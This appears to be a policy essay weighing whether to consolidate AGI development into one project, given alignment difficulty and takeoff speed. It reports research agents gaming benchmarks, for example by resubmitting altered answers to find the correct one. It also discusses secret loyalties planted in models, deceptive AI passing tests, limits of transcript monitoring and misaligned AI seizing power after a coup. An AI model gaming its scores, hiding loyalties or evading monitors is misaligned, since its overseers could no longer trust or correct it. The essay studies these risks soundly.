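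A commenter on *How difficult is AI Alignment?* similarly argued that Constitutional AI looks much more complicated than training on human ratings but may not be much harder for developers to use, because an AI supplies many of the ratings. The reply was that developers would still have to align that AI.

An early test used a problem where results could be scored against known answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes, which resembles people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent 7 days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's model Claude reached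 0.97 within 5 days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

That would be a very large speed-up if it held in general. The best method carried over to mathematics and coding problems the agents hadn't worked on, while another carried over only to mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they applied it badly. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. For example, they found the correct answer to a question by changing only that answer, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up.

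### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 proposed fixes

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tried the approach on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), giving in to jailbreaks, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

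For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open-weight model. After other agents surveyed the research literature, each of the five proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and submitted the code to a separate AI monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours. They shared their results and could build on each other's code.

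Chen and colleagues scored each method by what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero unless it improved the model's result on every benchmark. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The agents could not train on benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

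The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and models trained with them did better than the untrained model in almost all the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to pass particular tests.

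The comparison with human researchers is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and gave each up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven failures that the humans attempted. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%. But the 20% is an average over six human proposals, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best of those six. The humans also never saw a score or got a second try, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore see a division of labour rather than a direct contest, with people choosing what to measure, agents searching for methods, and people refining the promising ones.

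They also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one, which is closer to what an AGI project would need. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, and used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the two models were close in ability, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of simulated audit that produced the final score. Anthropic's normal training also has to deal with far more than ten failures. The result is encouraging about speed, but it provides little evidence on whether a model could align one far more capable than itself.

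All of this work concerns behaviour that existing tests can detect, which puts it mostly at the easy end of the difficulty scale. If AI researchers can fix such failures in days, D becomes very small there, and an extra 4 months are worth even less than the 11 points in the table. The case for consolidation depends mainly on whether AI researchers can also speed up the work in the middle and at the top of the scale.

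### Research that nobody can check

Some evidence suggests that agents still need people when the target isn't fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues gave some agents a human idea to start from and found that it didn't help. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that were creating benchmarks and found that humans still played a pivotal part, especially in coming up with ideas. These findings are compatible because an agent with a good score to improve may not need advice, but somebody still has to decide what the score should measure. As alignment gets harder, that decision becomes a larger part of the work.

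Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automation could go badly wrong at this point even if the AIs doing the research have no hidden aims. They imagine a project in which each generation of AI helps to judge whether the next is safe. Nobody can let a powerful system loose to see whether it does something catastrophic, so the project has to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. How much those substitutes reveal is a matter of judgement, and humans may consistently get it wrong. Agents trained to win human approval will then tend to make the mistakes that humans don't notice.

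Evidence from several papers is also hard to combine. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next system is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, and would all be wrong if that theory were false, then a 10% chance that the theory is false means at least a 10% chance that all ten are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to get worse when AIs do the research, because copies of one model have the same training and so tend to have the same blind spots.

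If a single project does all its safety research with one family of models, it could repeat the same mistake many times in its 7 months of work. Competing companies with different models would be less likely to share that mistake. A single project could protect itself by keeping several separately trained models and independent teams, but it would lose some of the efficiency that pooling was supposed to bring.

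In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a mistake. Physicists, for example, believed for decades that an ether carried light waves before they abandoned the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this, since the experiment that exposes the mistake may be the release of a misaligned system. Using AI to check the research isn't yet a solution either. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current agents are not good enough at locating reward hacking. Chen and colleagues did catch cheating in 39 of their 1,601 agent runs, but their agents weren't trying very hard to hide it.

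Wen and colleagues are more hopeful. If agents found a general way for weak supervisors to train strong models, developers could use it on problems with no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing such methods on questions that experts can answer but the supervisors can't. This approach might work at levels 4 and 5, where better supervision is enough. It is less promising at level 6, where good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of alignment, and least promising from level 8 upward.

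If AI can do only part of the work, the rest limits the overall speedup. Suppose half of a 60-month problem is checkable and AI does that half ten times faster. The median time to solve it falls to 33 months, and 4 extra months raise the chance of success from 0.8% to 6%. If AI sped up all the work tenfold, they would raise it from 24% to 56%. For a 6-month problem with half the work sped up, the median falls to 3.3 months and the same 4 months raise the chance from 46% to 77%, so they are worth about as much as they were without AI help.

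Some experiments will also take a long time no matter who runs them. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, in which case alignment could improve more slowly than capability. If training takes 30 minutes per attempt, five agents can finish the training for 150 attempts in 15 hours. If it takes three days per attempt, the same search takes 90 days, which is the leading company's whole 3-month lead. A project with 7 months could finish two such searches, or more if it had enough chips to run many attempts at once.

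## Why easier alignment makes concentrated control more dangerous

Anyone who wants to use AI to seize power needs AI that will cooperate. A system with its own aims might ignore orders, or follow them only while they served those aims. So research that keeps AGI from taking over can also make it more useful to a person trying to seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly involve this tradeoff.

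Once developers know how to align AI, it still matters whose goals it pursues. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call these people the AI's alignment target. If the target is a company's board, the definition of alignment doesn't protect anyone else. This problem would disappear, at least in theory, if the target included everyone whose interests matter morally.

An online essay, *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, gives two reasons to expect developers to align AGI to one person or a small group. First, following one person's instructions is easier to get right than pursuing everyone's values, because that person can watch the system develop and order it to shut down if something goes wrong. Second, it is more tempting, because people who run AGI projects tend to like power, and those who don't like it enough will probably lose it to somebody who does. The essay concludes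 that nobody would align AI with everyone's values even if they knew how. That is probably too strong, since developers already train models to refuse some of what their users want, but the same developers can also retrain them to comply.

An AI helping with a coup would also have to adapt as the coup leader's goals change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, where an AI's goals match its target's current goals, from dynamic alignment, where they continue to match when the target's goals change. A coup takes many steps and the plan will change along the way, so a statically aligned system would be unreliable for carrying one out.

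### Relative and absolute risk

Martin (2023) argues in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* that the easier alignment is, the bigger a problem misuse is relative to misalignment. Assuming somebody builds AI powerful enough to transform the world, people can misuse it equally badly once it is aligned, whether aligning it took a week or ten years. But the danger from misaligned AI shrinks as alignment gets easier, so misuse makes up a larger share of the remaining danger.

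That doesn't tell us how likely a power grab is. Let a be the probability that developers align the AI, and g the probability that somebody then uses it to seize power. If a power grab needs aligned AI, its probability is

a × g

In the earlier illustration, developers with a 3-month lead had an 86% chance of success if alignment took about a month, 24% if it took about 6 months, and 0.1% if it took about 60 months. If g is 5%, the chances of a power grab are 4.3%, 1.2% and 0.005%. If g is 0.1%, they are one-fiftieth as large. Martin's claim is true for both values of g, but there is much reason to worry about who controls the project only if g is 5%.

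Nobody has a good estimate of g. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), whose *AI-Enabled Coups* is the most detailed study of the problem, make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. They point out that a leader needn't start out wanting to be a dictator. Someone might want a little more power at each stage, or come to believe that only seizing control would prevent a catastrophe. They also suspect that many people would try only if they found themselves in a position to succeed. If so, g depends heavily on opportunity, and consolidation could raise it without making anyone more ambitious.

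Easy alignment could also raise g. If aligning an AI takes hundreds of specialists, a would-be dictator needs their help, and any of them could refuse or talk to a journalist. If it takes only a few people using a standard method, fewer people are in a position to refuse or leak. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method could also make it easier to train "pernicious systems", as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note.

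But misuse includes more than power grabs, and consolidation does not affect every kind of misuse in the same way. A single project that guards its models closely might keep terrorists from using them to make a biological weapon, while giving its own leaders more power. Someone who mainly fears terrorists could therefore accept Martin's claim and take it as a reason to consolidate.

### Why AI may be easier to control than people

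People are hard to control. An employer can offer money, a school can teach and a government can spread propaganda, but none of them can decide what a person thinks. An AI developer has much more control over its system. It chooses the training data and the reward for each action, then tests the result in as many situations as its resources allow. It can try many ways of making the same request, resetting the system each time so that it doesn't remember the failed attempts. It can also alter the system's internal workings directly.

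Methods of controlling AI should also improve faster than methods of controlling people. Researchers can restore a model to exactly the same state and repeat an experiment, which they can't do with a person. A method that costs millions to develop can still pay for itself, because it works on every copy of the model.

If this argument is right, rich owners will be able to buy loyal, intelligent labour. A billionaire can already hire thousands of clever people, but they have consciences and can quit. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described AGI as "a country of geniuses in a data center". *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on AI and the concentration of power, discusses who would rule that country. The candidates include the AI itself and the company that owns the data centre. The easier alignment gets, the more likely it is that the company would rule rather than the AI.

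Jailbreaking is a way for users, rather than the developer, to control a model, although people often cite it as evidence that AI is hard to control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that different methods of control require different access. Anyone who can use a model can try to jailbreak it. Retraining it on new human ratings requires permission to fine-tune it, and changing its internal representations requires access to its internals, which normally only the developer has. So the people in charge of the project have the most powerful tools for controlling the model.

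The argument may still overstate how obedient AI will be. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 show that their developers' control was incomplete. AI could also spread power, because running a trained model costs much less than training it. Millions of people could use a model that only a rich developer could have built. But the developer would have to be willing to sell access, and consolidation could make it less willing.

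### What consolidation adds to each route to a coup

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI that surpasses human experts could make a coup easier. One is replacing the people a coup leader would otherwise have to persuade. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be as well. But coups elsewhere have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. Robots that obeyed one person could replace those battalions. In the civil service, obedient AI could replace officials who might refuse an illegal order, including the people who run elections.

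An army might accept such systems because the head of state often commands it already. It is also hard to specify when a robot should disobey its commander, especially in a constitutional crisis where two authorities disagree about the law. In a war, generals might put robots into service before anyone had decided when they should disobey.

Consolidation would probably make the developer and the government less independent of each other. Forethought observes that there is only one president, with limited time for AI companies. A president can't work closely with ten companies but could work closely with one national project, which would then gain access to the state's other resources. If the project also supplied all the army's AI, a president who controlled the project would have no other supplier to worry about.

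Davidson and colleagues' next route is secret loyalty, where an AI appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. Suppose a chief executive replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation does the same to its successors. Years later, the company sells the army a system that passes every test but would still act on a secret order from the executive. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but the deception is crude and easy to find. Today, other employees would probably notice the large amount of technical work needed to add a secret loyalty to a major model, but there may be no employees left to notice once AI does that work.

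Consolidation removes the rivals who might expose such a plot. The project would then know far more than any outsider about hiding and finding secret loyalties. It could audit itself, but Davidson and colleagues warn that the AI conducting the audit might have the same secret loyalty. A government could use one company's AI to monitor another's if there were several developers, but with only one developer, a single secret loyalty could affect every AI system in the government and the army.

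A small group could also gain exclusive access to the strongest systems. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if AI becomes as computationally efficient as the human brain, the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies by 2030. A few people with that workforce might hack an army's robots, secretly design and build weapons, run an unbeatable election campaign, or find legal ways around a constitution. Executives could claim they needed unmonitored access for productivity, and officials could demand it for national security. They might hide what the systems could do, since many outsiders would know only the versions on sale.

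Public access matters because ordinary people, courts and opposition parties could use similar AI to defend themselves. Competition gives companies a strong reason to sell better products sooner and more cheaply, because a company that keeps its best model to itself may lose customers to one that doesn't. A single project wouldn't face that risk, so Forethought expects the rest of the world to have less access to advanced AI under consolidation. Even a short delay in access could matter if AI is improving quickly.

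Davidson and colleagues combine these routes in an imaginary national programme called Project Prometheus. The United States centralises its AI development in 2030 and puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation has AI good enough to discover this. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, combat robots surround the White House, and Reeves declares himself head of state.

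The story shows how one safeguard after another could disappear, but it is not evidence of how often this would happen. It also assumes near-perfect alignment. The adviser gives Reeves what he wants, every new generation of AI keeps the secret, and the robots stop at the White House instead of pursuing plans of their own. Any time an AI disobeyed, somebody would have a chance to discover the plot, so the story becomes less plausible as alignment gets harder.

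### Could easy alignment also make AI refuse?

If developers can easily make AI do what they want, they can train it to refuse to help with a coup. This is a serious reply to the worry about obedient AI. Soldiers sometimes follow illegal orders, so a robot army that reliably refused them could be safer than a human one.

Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to follow the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties or disable a project's security. They suggest dividing command of military robots so that no single person controls enough of them to stage a coup. They also raise the possibility of forbidding fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

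These rules would be hard to write well. A leader can do a lot of damage legally, for instance by enforcing existing laws only against opponents. Somebody also has to decide what the AI should do when a rule is ambiguous. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote the rule, they gain power over it, including through intentions that nobody else knew about. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, it may accept a loophole that no sensible person would.

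When alignment is easy, removing an AI's refusals is easy too. AI companies already keep versions of their models with few safeguards for internal use, and their researchers routinely retrain models. The risk therefore depends on who can change the AI and whether anyone else would find out. A project could split development between teams and require several people to approve each change. It could also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places so that people could detect later tampering. Davidson and colleagues say these protections must also work against senior executives, who have the most power to get around them.

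Refusal training should at least deter opportunists. A president who has to fire three committees and retrain an AI army before attempting a coup is less likely to try than one who can just give an order. But a determined leader of the only project might eventually remove every refusal. If there were several projects, a leader who did this at one would still face the others' AI.

### Checks within a single project

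A government could also design a single project to have less power. Forethought suggests limiting it to initial training and safety testing, and requiring it to supply outside sellers with models nearly as good as its best. The law could bar the project from making money, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. Davidson and colleagues would add oversight by legislators, courts and, preferably, allied governments, and would prevent any official from making major decisions alone.

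Outside sellers would spread power most if their models were close to the best. A project that licensed only a model a year behind its best would still be far stronger than its customers, even with many sellers. Sellers of the same model would also all pass on any secret loyalty in it, so adding sellers would improve access more than detection.

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill considers what should happen if the first AGI project becomes so powerful that it is in effect a world government. He would prefer a group of democracies to run it, because if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. Under one person, one vote, a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Equal votes for every country would give people in small countries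 far more influence than people in large ones. The arrangement would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years.

MacAskill limits the group to democracies partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept a global vote. He also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. He holds these views weakly, and says the possibility of a world government makes these features more desirable but that other considerations could outweigh them.

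Shared control protects people only if the votes come with real control over the AI. Suppose three governments run the project, and each has an independent 10% chance of becoming authoritarian. The chance that all three do is 0.1%, so a rule requiring unanimous consent would be very safe if every government obeyed it. But there is a 27% chance that at least one becomes authoritarian, and if that country has all the data centres on its territory, it could send in soldiers and ignore the vote. Keeping essential parts of the system in different countries would make this harder.

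A coalition can also remove an outside check on the project. MacAskill notes that other countries might restrain a single nation's project by refusing to supply parts that its chips depend on. If all the countries in the chip supply chain joined the project, outsiders would lose that leverage, though the members would gain power over each other.

All these safeguards are easier to drop than competition. A single project that stops sharing its best models loses no customers and becomes stronger than the people who would object. Forethought says it hasn't seen a plan that is nearly robust enough to stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. The essay *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* argues that a democracy in control of AGI "only needs to fail once", because the new ruler might then stay in power forever.

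Davidson and colleagues reply that some rules are hard for one person to remove. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and legislators who have access to powerful AI will resist losing it. The supplier example works much less well for a national project, because the government would be both supplier and customer. Legislators' access is a better safeguard, since trying to take it away would antagonize them while they still had AI.

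Competition isn't permanent either, since companies can merge or collude, and one can pull far ahead. Safeguards also don't have to last forever if a temporary arrangement leads to a better one. But a government that consolidates its developers gives up competition, which is already a check, and has to rely on several others that it hasn't built yet.

### Several companies under one government

Consolidation adds less danger if power would become concentrated anyway. *All Watched Over* points out that more intelligent AI has required more computing power, data and electricity, so only a few organisations may be able to afford it. Forethought agrees that rising costs could reduce the number of projects, but doubts that only one will remain. For example, if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit.

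A private company with AGI could be dangerous even without a merger. MacAskill expects its AGI to answer by default either to the chief executive or to the board and shareholders, and an executive with AGI might outwit or ignore the board. But the government already has an army and can step in against a company, which is much harder to do against a government project. Nationalising an AGI company would therefore reduce the risk from its chief executive but raise the risk from the head of state.

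Governments don't need to merge companies to control them, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggested. Officials could tell AGI developers that national security requires the government to make the important decisions. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was independent, but the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI instead.

Whether competition between AI companies makes a presidential coup harder depends on how much of the country's AI the president needs. Suppose there are five companies, each with an independent 80% chance of refusing to help. If one company's systems are enough, the chance that all five refuse is only 33%, so a single project with the same 80% chance of refusing would be safer. If the president needs most of the country's systems, at least three of the five companies would have to agree. The chance of that is about 6%, compared with 20% for a single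 project, so five companies would be much safer.

Governments can influence which case applies. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several independent developers, so that one compromised supplier can't give someone control of the whole force. The developers also need to be free to refuse orders, because five companies that all obeyed the same president would offer little more protection than a single project.

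Forethought tentatively prefers several AGI projects to one, partly because its researchers are optimistic about alignment. They put the chance of a misalignment catastrophe below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. They also think the number of projects matters less than the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement. Davidson and colleagues similarly advise against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, but this is weak confirmation because two of those three researchers also wrote Forethought's note.

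### AI that obeys well enough for a coup

If alignment is moderately difficult, an AI might obey well enough to help with a power grab and still be misaligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that alignment comes in degrees. Partial alignment could be enough to prevent an AI takeover without making the AI very useful to a dictator. It could also barely reduce the risk of an AI takeover while letting people misuse the AI in ways that would be catastrophic even if they succeeded only once.

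At levels 4 and 5 of the difficulty scale, AI behaves well on tasks that people can check. Such an AI could plausibly be reliable enough to carry out a coup but not to advise its leader honestly. Much of the work in a coup is easy to check, because the leader can see whether the robots have surrounded the parliament or the opposition's phones have stopped working. It is much harder to check whether the same AI is giving honest advice about what will happen next year.

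At levels 6 and 7, the AI might help because the coup serves its own hidden aims. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup might succeed only until the AI seized power for itself. An obviously misaligned AI would pose less of this risk, because fewer people would trust it with a coup. A coup attempt could also make an AI takeover easier, because the leader has to give the AI weapons and access to government systems, and can't ask many people to watch it without revealing the plot.

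The formula a × g therefore leaves out some attempts. If b is the probability that the AI is misaligned but obeys well enough for someone to start a coup with it, and people are equally willing to use it, the chance of an attempt is

(a + b) × g

If alignment needs about 6 months of work, a 3-month lead gives a 24% chance of success. Suppose half of the failures produce AI that seems obedient, so b is 38%. If g is 5%, the chance of an attempt is 3.1%, compared with 1.2% if we count only aligned AI.

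Now suppose consolidation extends the lead to 7 months but also gives the project's leaders more opportunity to seize power, which doubles g to 10%. The chance of successful alignment rises to 56% and b falls to 22%, so the chance of an attempted power grab rises to 7.8%. If safeguards kept g at 5%, that chance would be 3.9%. Most of the added danger in this example therefore comes from the leaders' greater opportunity, which a government can reduce without giving up the extra months of safety work.

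## How takeoff speed changes the comparison

A 4-month lead is worth more when AI is improving quickly, because the lead in capability is the lead in months multiplied by the rate of progress.

### From months to capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score has recently been rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, the 4 months that consolidation adds in the earlier example correspond to a 5-point rise. At a hypothetical rate ten times faster, they would correspond to a 50-point rise.

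Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A 50-point lead is about three times that gap.

Their figures also convert points into effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. They estimate that the index rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. A 5-point lead therefore equals having twice the effective compute, and a 50-point lead equals having more than 2,000 times as much. Nobody has data on two developers that far apart, so the relationship might not hold.

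### Less time to correct mistakes

Suppose AI becomes dangerous at some level of capability, and people can still correct its mistakes for the next 30 index points. Developers cross that stretch in 24 months in a slow takeoff of 15 points a year, and in 2.4 months in a fast takeoff of 150 points a year. The leader can also pause for the length of its usable lead, which is 3 months without consolidation and 7 months with it. Consolidation therefore extends the total time from 27 to 31 months in the slow takeoff, and from 5.4 to 9.4 months in the fast one.

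If alignment needs about 6 months of work, with the same uncertainty as in the earlier calculations, consolidation raises the chance of finishing from 93% to 95% in the slow takeoff and from 46% to 67% in the fast takeoff.

This assumes that alignment research goes no faster in a fast takeoff. If AI researchers sped it up tenfold as well, the leader would have about a 99% chance of finishing even without consolidation. So the extra months matter much more in a fast takeoff only if safety research falls behind.

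Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks AI that improves AI is likely to speed up capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, a company's own deliberations or society's ability to respond. One possible reason, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that progress may accelerate mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Much of the harder alignment work isn't easy to check.

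Safety research also has to compete for chips. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work in a sample week in July 2026. For research that AI was driving, the share was about 12%. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure, since safety research can take a lot of time without using many chips.

People's attention is even harder to scale up. Raj reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work each week, and that about 50 of them reach a human. If the agents did ten times as much work and human reviewers still read only 50 transcripts a week, the reviewers would see one flagged transcript in 20,000 instead of one in 2,000.

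Ord adds two dangers that extra months might not remove. First, if each new model is a much bigger jump, society can't learn from the harm that intermediate models would have done. A single national project could make this worse by keeping any intermediate models secret. Second, one misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later system it helps to build. The corruption would spread less far if competing developers built their successors separately, whereas a single project might have no uncorrupted system to fall back on.

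### When a lead becomes decisive

In the earlier example, the leading company is 3 months ahead of its domestic rival. That lead is less than 4 index points at the recent pace and about 38 points at ten times that pace. Ord therefore thinks a fast takeoff makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. The leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage over a competitor that started only slightly later.

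But a large lead in capability doesn't automatically bring a lead in power. Rendall and colleagues describe a dispute about whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. Some analysts fear that it could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that a rival could defeat these plans with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly. New weapons also have to be procured and produced, which may take longer than inventing them.

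The leader's advantage may not last long. If the leader's progress levels off, a rival 4 months behind reaches the same level 4 months later, however large the capability gap was at its widest. To dominate permanently, the leader has to use its temporary superiority to stop the rival from catching up.

Fear of a decisive advantage could be dangerous even if nobody can get one. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than missiles, so two countries could disagree about which is ahead. A country that expects its rival to become unbeatable within months has a reason to attack first. Announcing a national project could create that fear before anyone knows whether takeoff will be fast.

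Domestic institutions would also struggle to keep up. Suppose a court takes a year to decide whether a project may keep its best models to itself. By the time it rules, AI has improved by 15 points in a slow takeoff and 150 in a fast one. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress in a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions coming in rapid succession. Legislators would have to take up each decision before they had dealt with the last.

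### If one developer would dominate anyway

A fast takeoff weakens the objection that consolidation reduces competition, because a single developer is more likely to come to dominate anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this without consolidation is 10% in a slow takeoff and 70% in a fast one. If consolidation raises it to 90% in both, it adds 80 percentage points in the slow takeoff but only 20 in the fast one.

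Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on a single Western project, don't think that outcome is inevitable. They suggest three ways to prevent it:

- Outsiders would oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI, so that it couldn't seek influence illegitimately.
- The leader would have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.
- The leader would have to sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

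They think measures like these could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely if governments implemented them well, although the leader would still be hugely powerful.

The rule on selling weights limits the leader's advantage in capability rather than in months. A tenfold difference in effective compute is about 15 index points, which is a year of progress at the recent pace but only about five weeks at ten times that pace. The rule therefore keeps rivals closer in time as takeoff speeds up. That helps prevent domination, but a leader who pauses for more than five weeks may be overtaken. A government that used this rule would give away the lead that consolidation is supposed to create, and thieves would have more copies of the weights to steal. Outside oversight doesn't have this drawback, and selling access has less of it because customers don't receive the weights.

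### Why a fast takeoff may also be a hard one

Researchers can test alignment methods only on systems that already exist. In a slow takeoff, each system is slightly more capable than the last, so they have a good chance of noticing when a method begins to fail. If AI improves by 50 points between one round of tests and the next, all their evidence comes from much weaker systems. A problem at level 5 of the difficulty scale could become more like one at level 8 because nobody had time to study the steps in between.

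Fast progress could make AI cheaper to run without making it smarter. Ord notes that some models of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, describe this kind of progress. A project might go from a million AI workers to a billion that are no more intelligent. Methods that aligned one worker would probably still work on its copies, although a billion of them might interact in unexpected ways. The person in charge would have a thousand times as many workers, so the danger of a power grab could grow much more than the danger of AI takeover.

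Alignment difficulty can also slow takeoff. A careful developer wouldn't let an AI it distrusted design the next one, and so would give up much of the possible speed, but a developer with a close rival might take the risk. Consolidation could therefore slow takeoff when alignment is hard, provided that the project's leaders recognise the problem.

### Four combinations of difficulty and speed

In the table, alignment is easy if ordinary care is enough, and hard if it needs more research than a company with a 3-month lead could finish. If alignment is impossible, the remedy is a moratorium, whether takeoff is fast or slow.

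| Case | For consolidating | Against consolidating |
|---|---|---|
| Easy alignment, slow takeoff | One project may be better at keeping obedient AI away from terrorists. | Companies have time to make their AI safe, and governments have time to require it. Consolidation mainly concentrates power. |
| Easy alignment, fast takeoff | One company might dominate anyway, and a public project could have checks built in from the start. | The project's leaders would have obedient AI and a huge lead, and nobody else would have long to stop a power grab. |
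| Hard alignment, slow takeoff | Without domestic rivals, a project can stop for longer each time it finds a problem. | A few extra months add little to years of research, and there is time to negotiate limits between competitors. |
| Hard alignment, fast takeoff | There is little time apart from the lead, so each extra month matters a lot. | Even a longer lead may not be enough, and a national race could bring the danger sooner. |

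The safety case for consolidation is strongest when alignment is hard and takeoff is fast, as long as the work takes months rather than years, and weakest when alignment is easy and takeoff is slow. If fast takeoff tends to come with hard alignment, these two cases are more likely than the mixed ones, so evidence about speed should affect opinions about consolidation more than it would if speed and difficulty were unrelated.

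A fast takeoff with easy alignment is the most worrying case for supporters of consolidation. At the time, it might look the same as a fast takeoff with hard alignment, because a deceptive AI can behave as well in every test as an aligned one. A government could consolidate development to gain time to solve a hard alignment problem, and then find that it had given a few people control of perfectly obedient AI.

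### How fast takeoff might be

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development: improving AI software, designing better chips, and using robots to build more chips. They expect AI to automate software research first and chip production last.

| What AI automates | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Who would hold power |
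|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, possibly a single company |
| Software and chip research | Many months to produce enough new chips | About 75% | Also chip suppliers in countries such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software research, chip research and chip production | Years to build new factories | About 90% | Also mining, construction and energy industries, including those in China and the Gulf states |

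The percentages are very rough, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

A national project benefits most from its lead if software improvements alone are enough to sustain rapid progress, because it already has the chips it needs. If training a model takes 3 months, a 3-month lead is one model generation and a 7-month lead is about two. But if progress depends on building factories, a country with more industrial capacity could overtake the one with the best software. Davidson and colleagues also describe a bumpy takeoff, in which software improves rapidly until effective compute has grown about a thousandfold, then more slowly until chip production catches up. A rival 7 months behind might close most of the gap during the slowdown.

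In March 2025, Davidson thought AI would most likely make three years of progress in one year, and possibly as much as ten years of progress, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. At three times the recent pace, a 4-month lead amounts to 15 index points.

Some models predict that capability would rise towards infinity by a particular date, which Ord thinks is much harder to achieve than those models suggest. They treat improvement as continuous, whereas real improvements come in rounds, and each round takes time. He calls this the generation time. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Capability becomes infinite by a finite date only if

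ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

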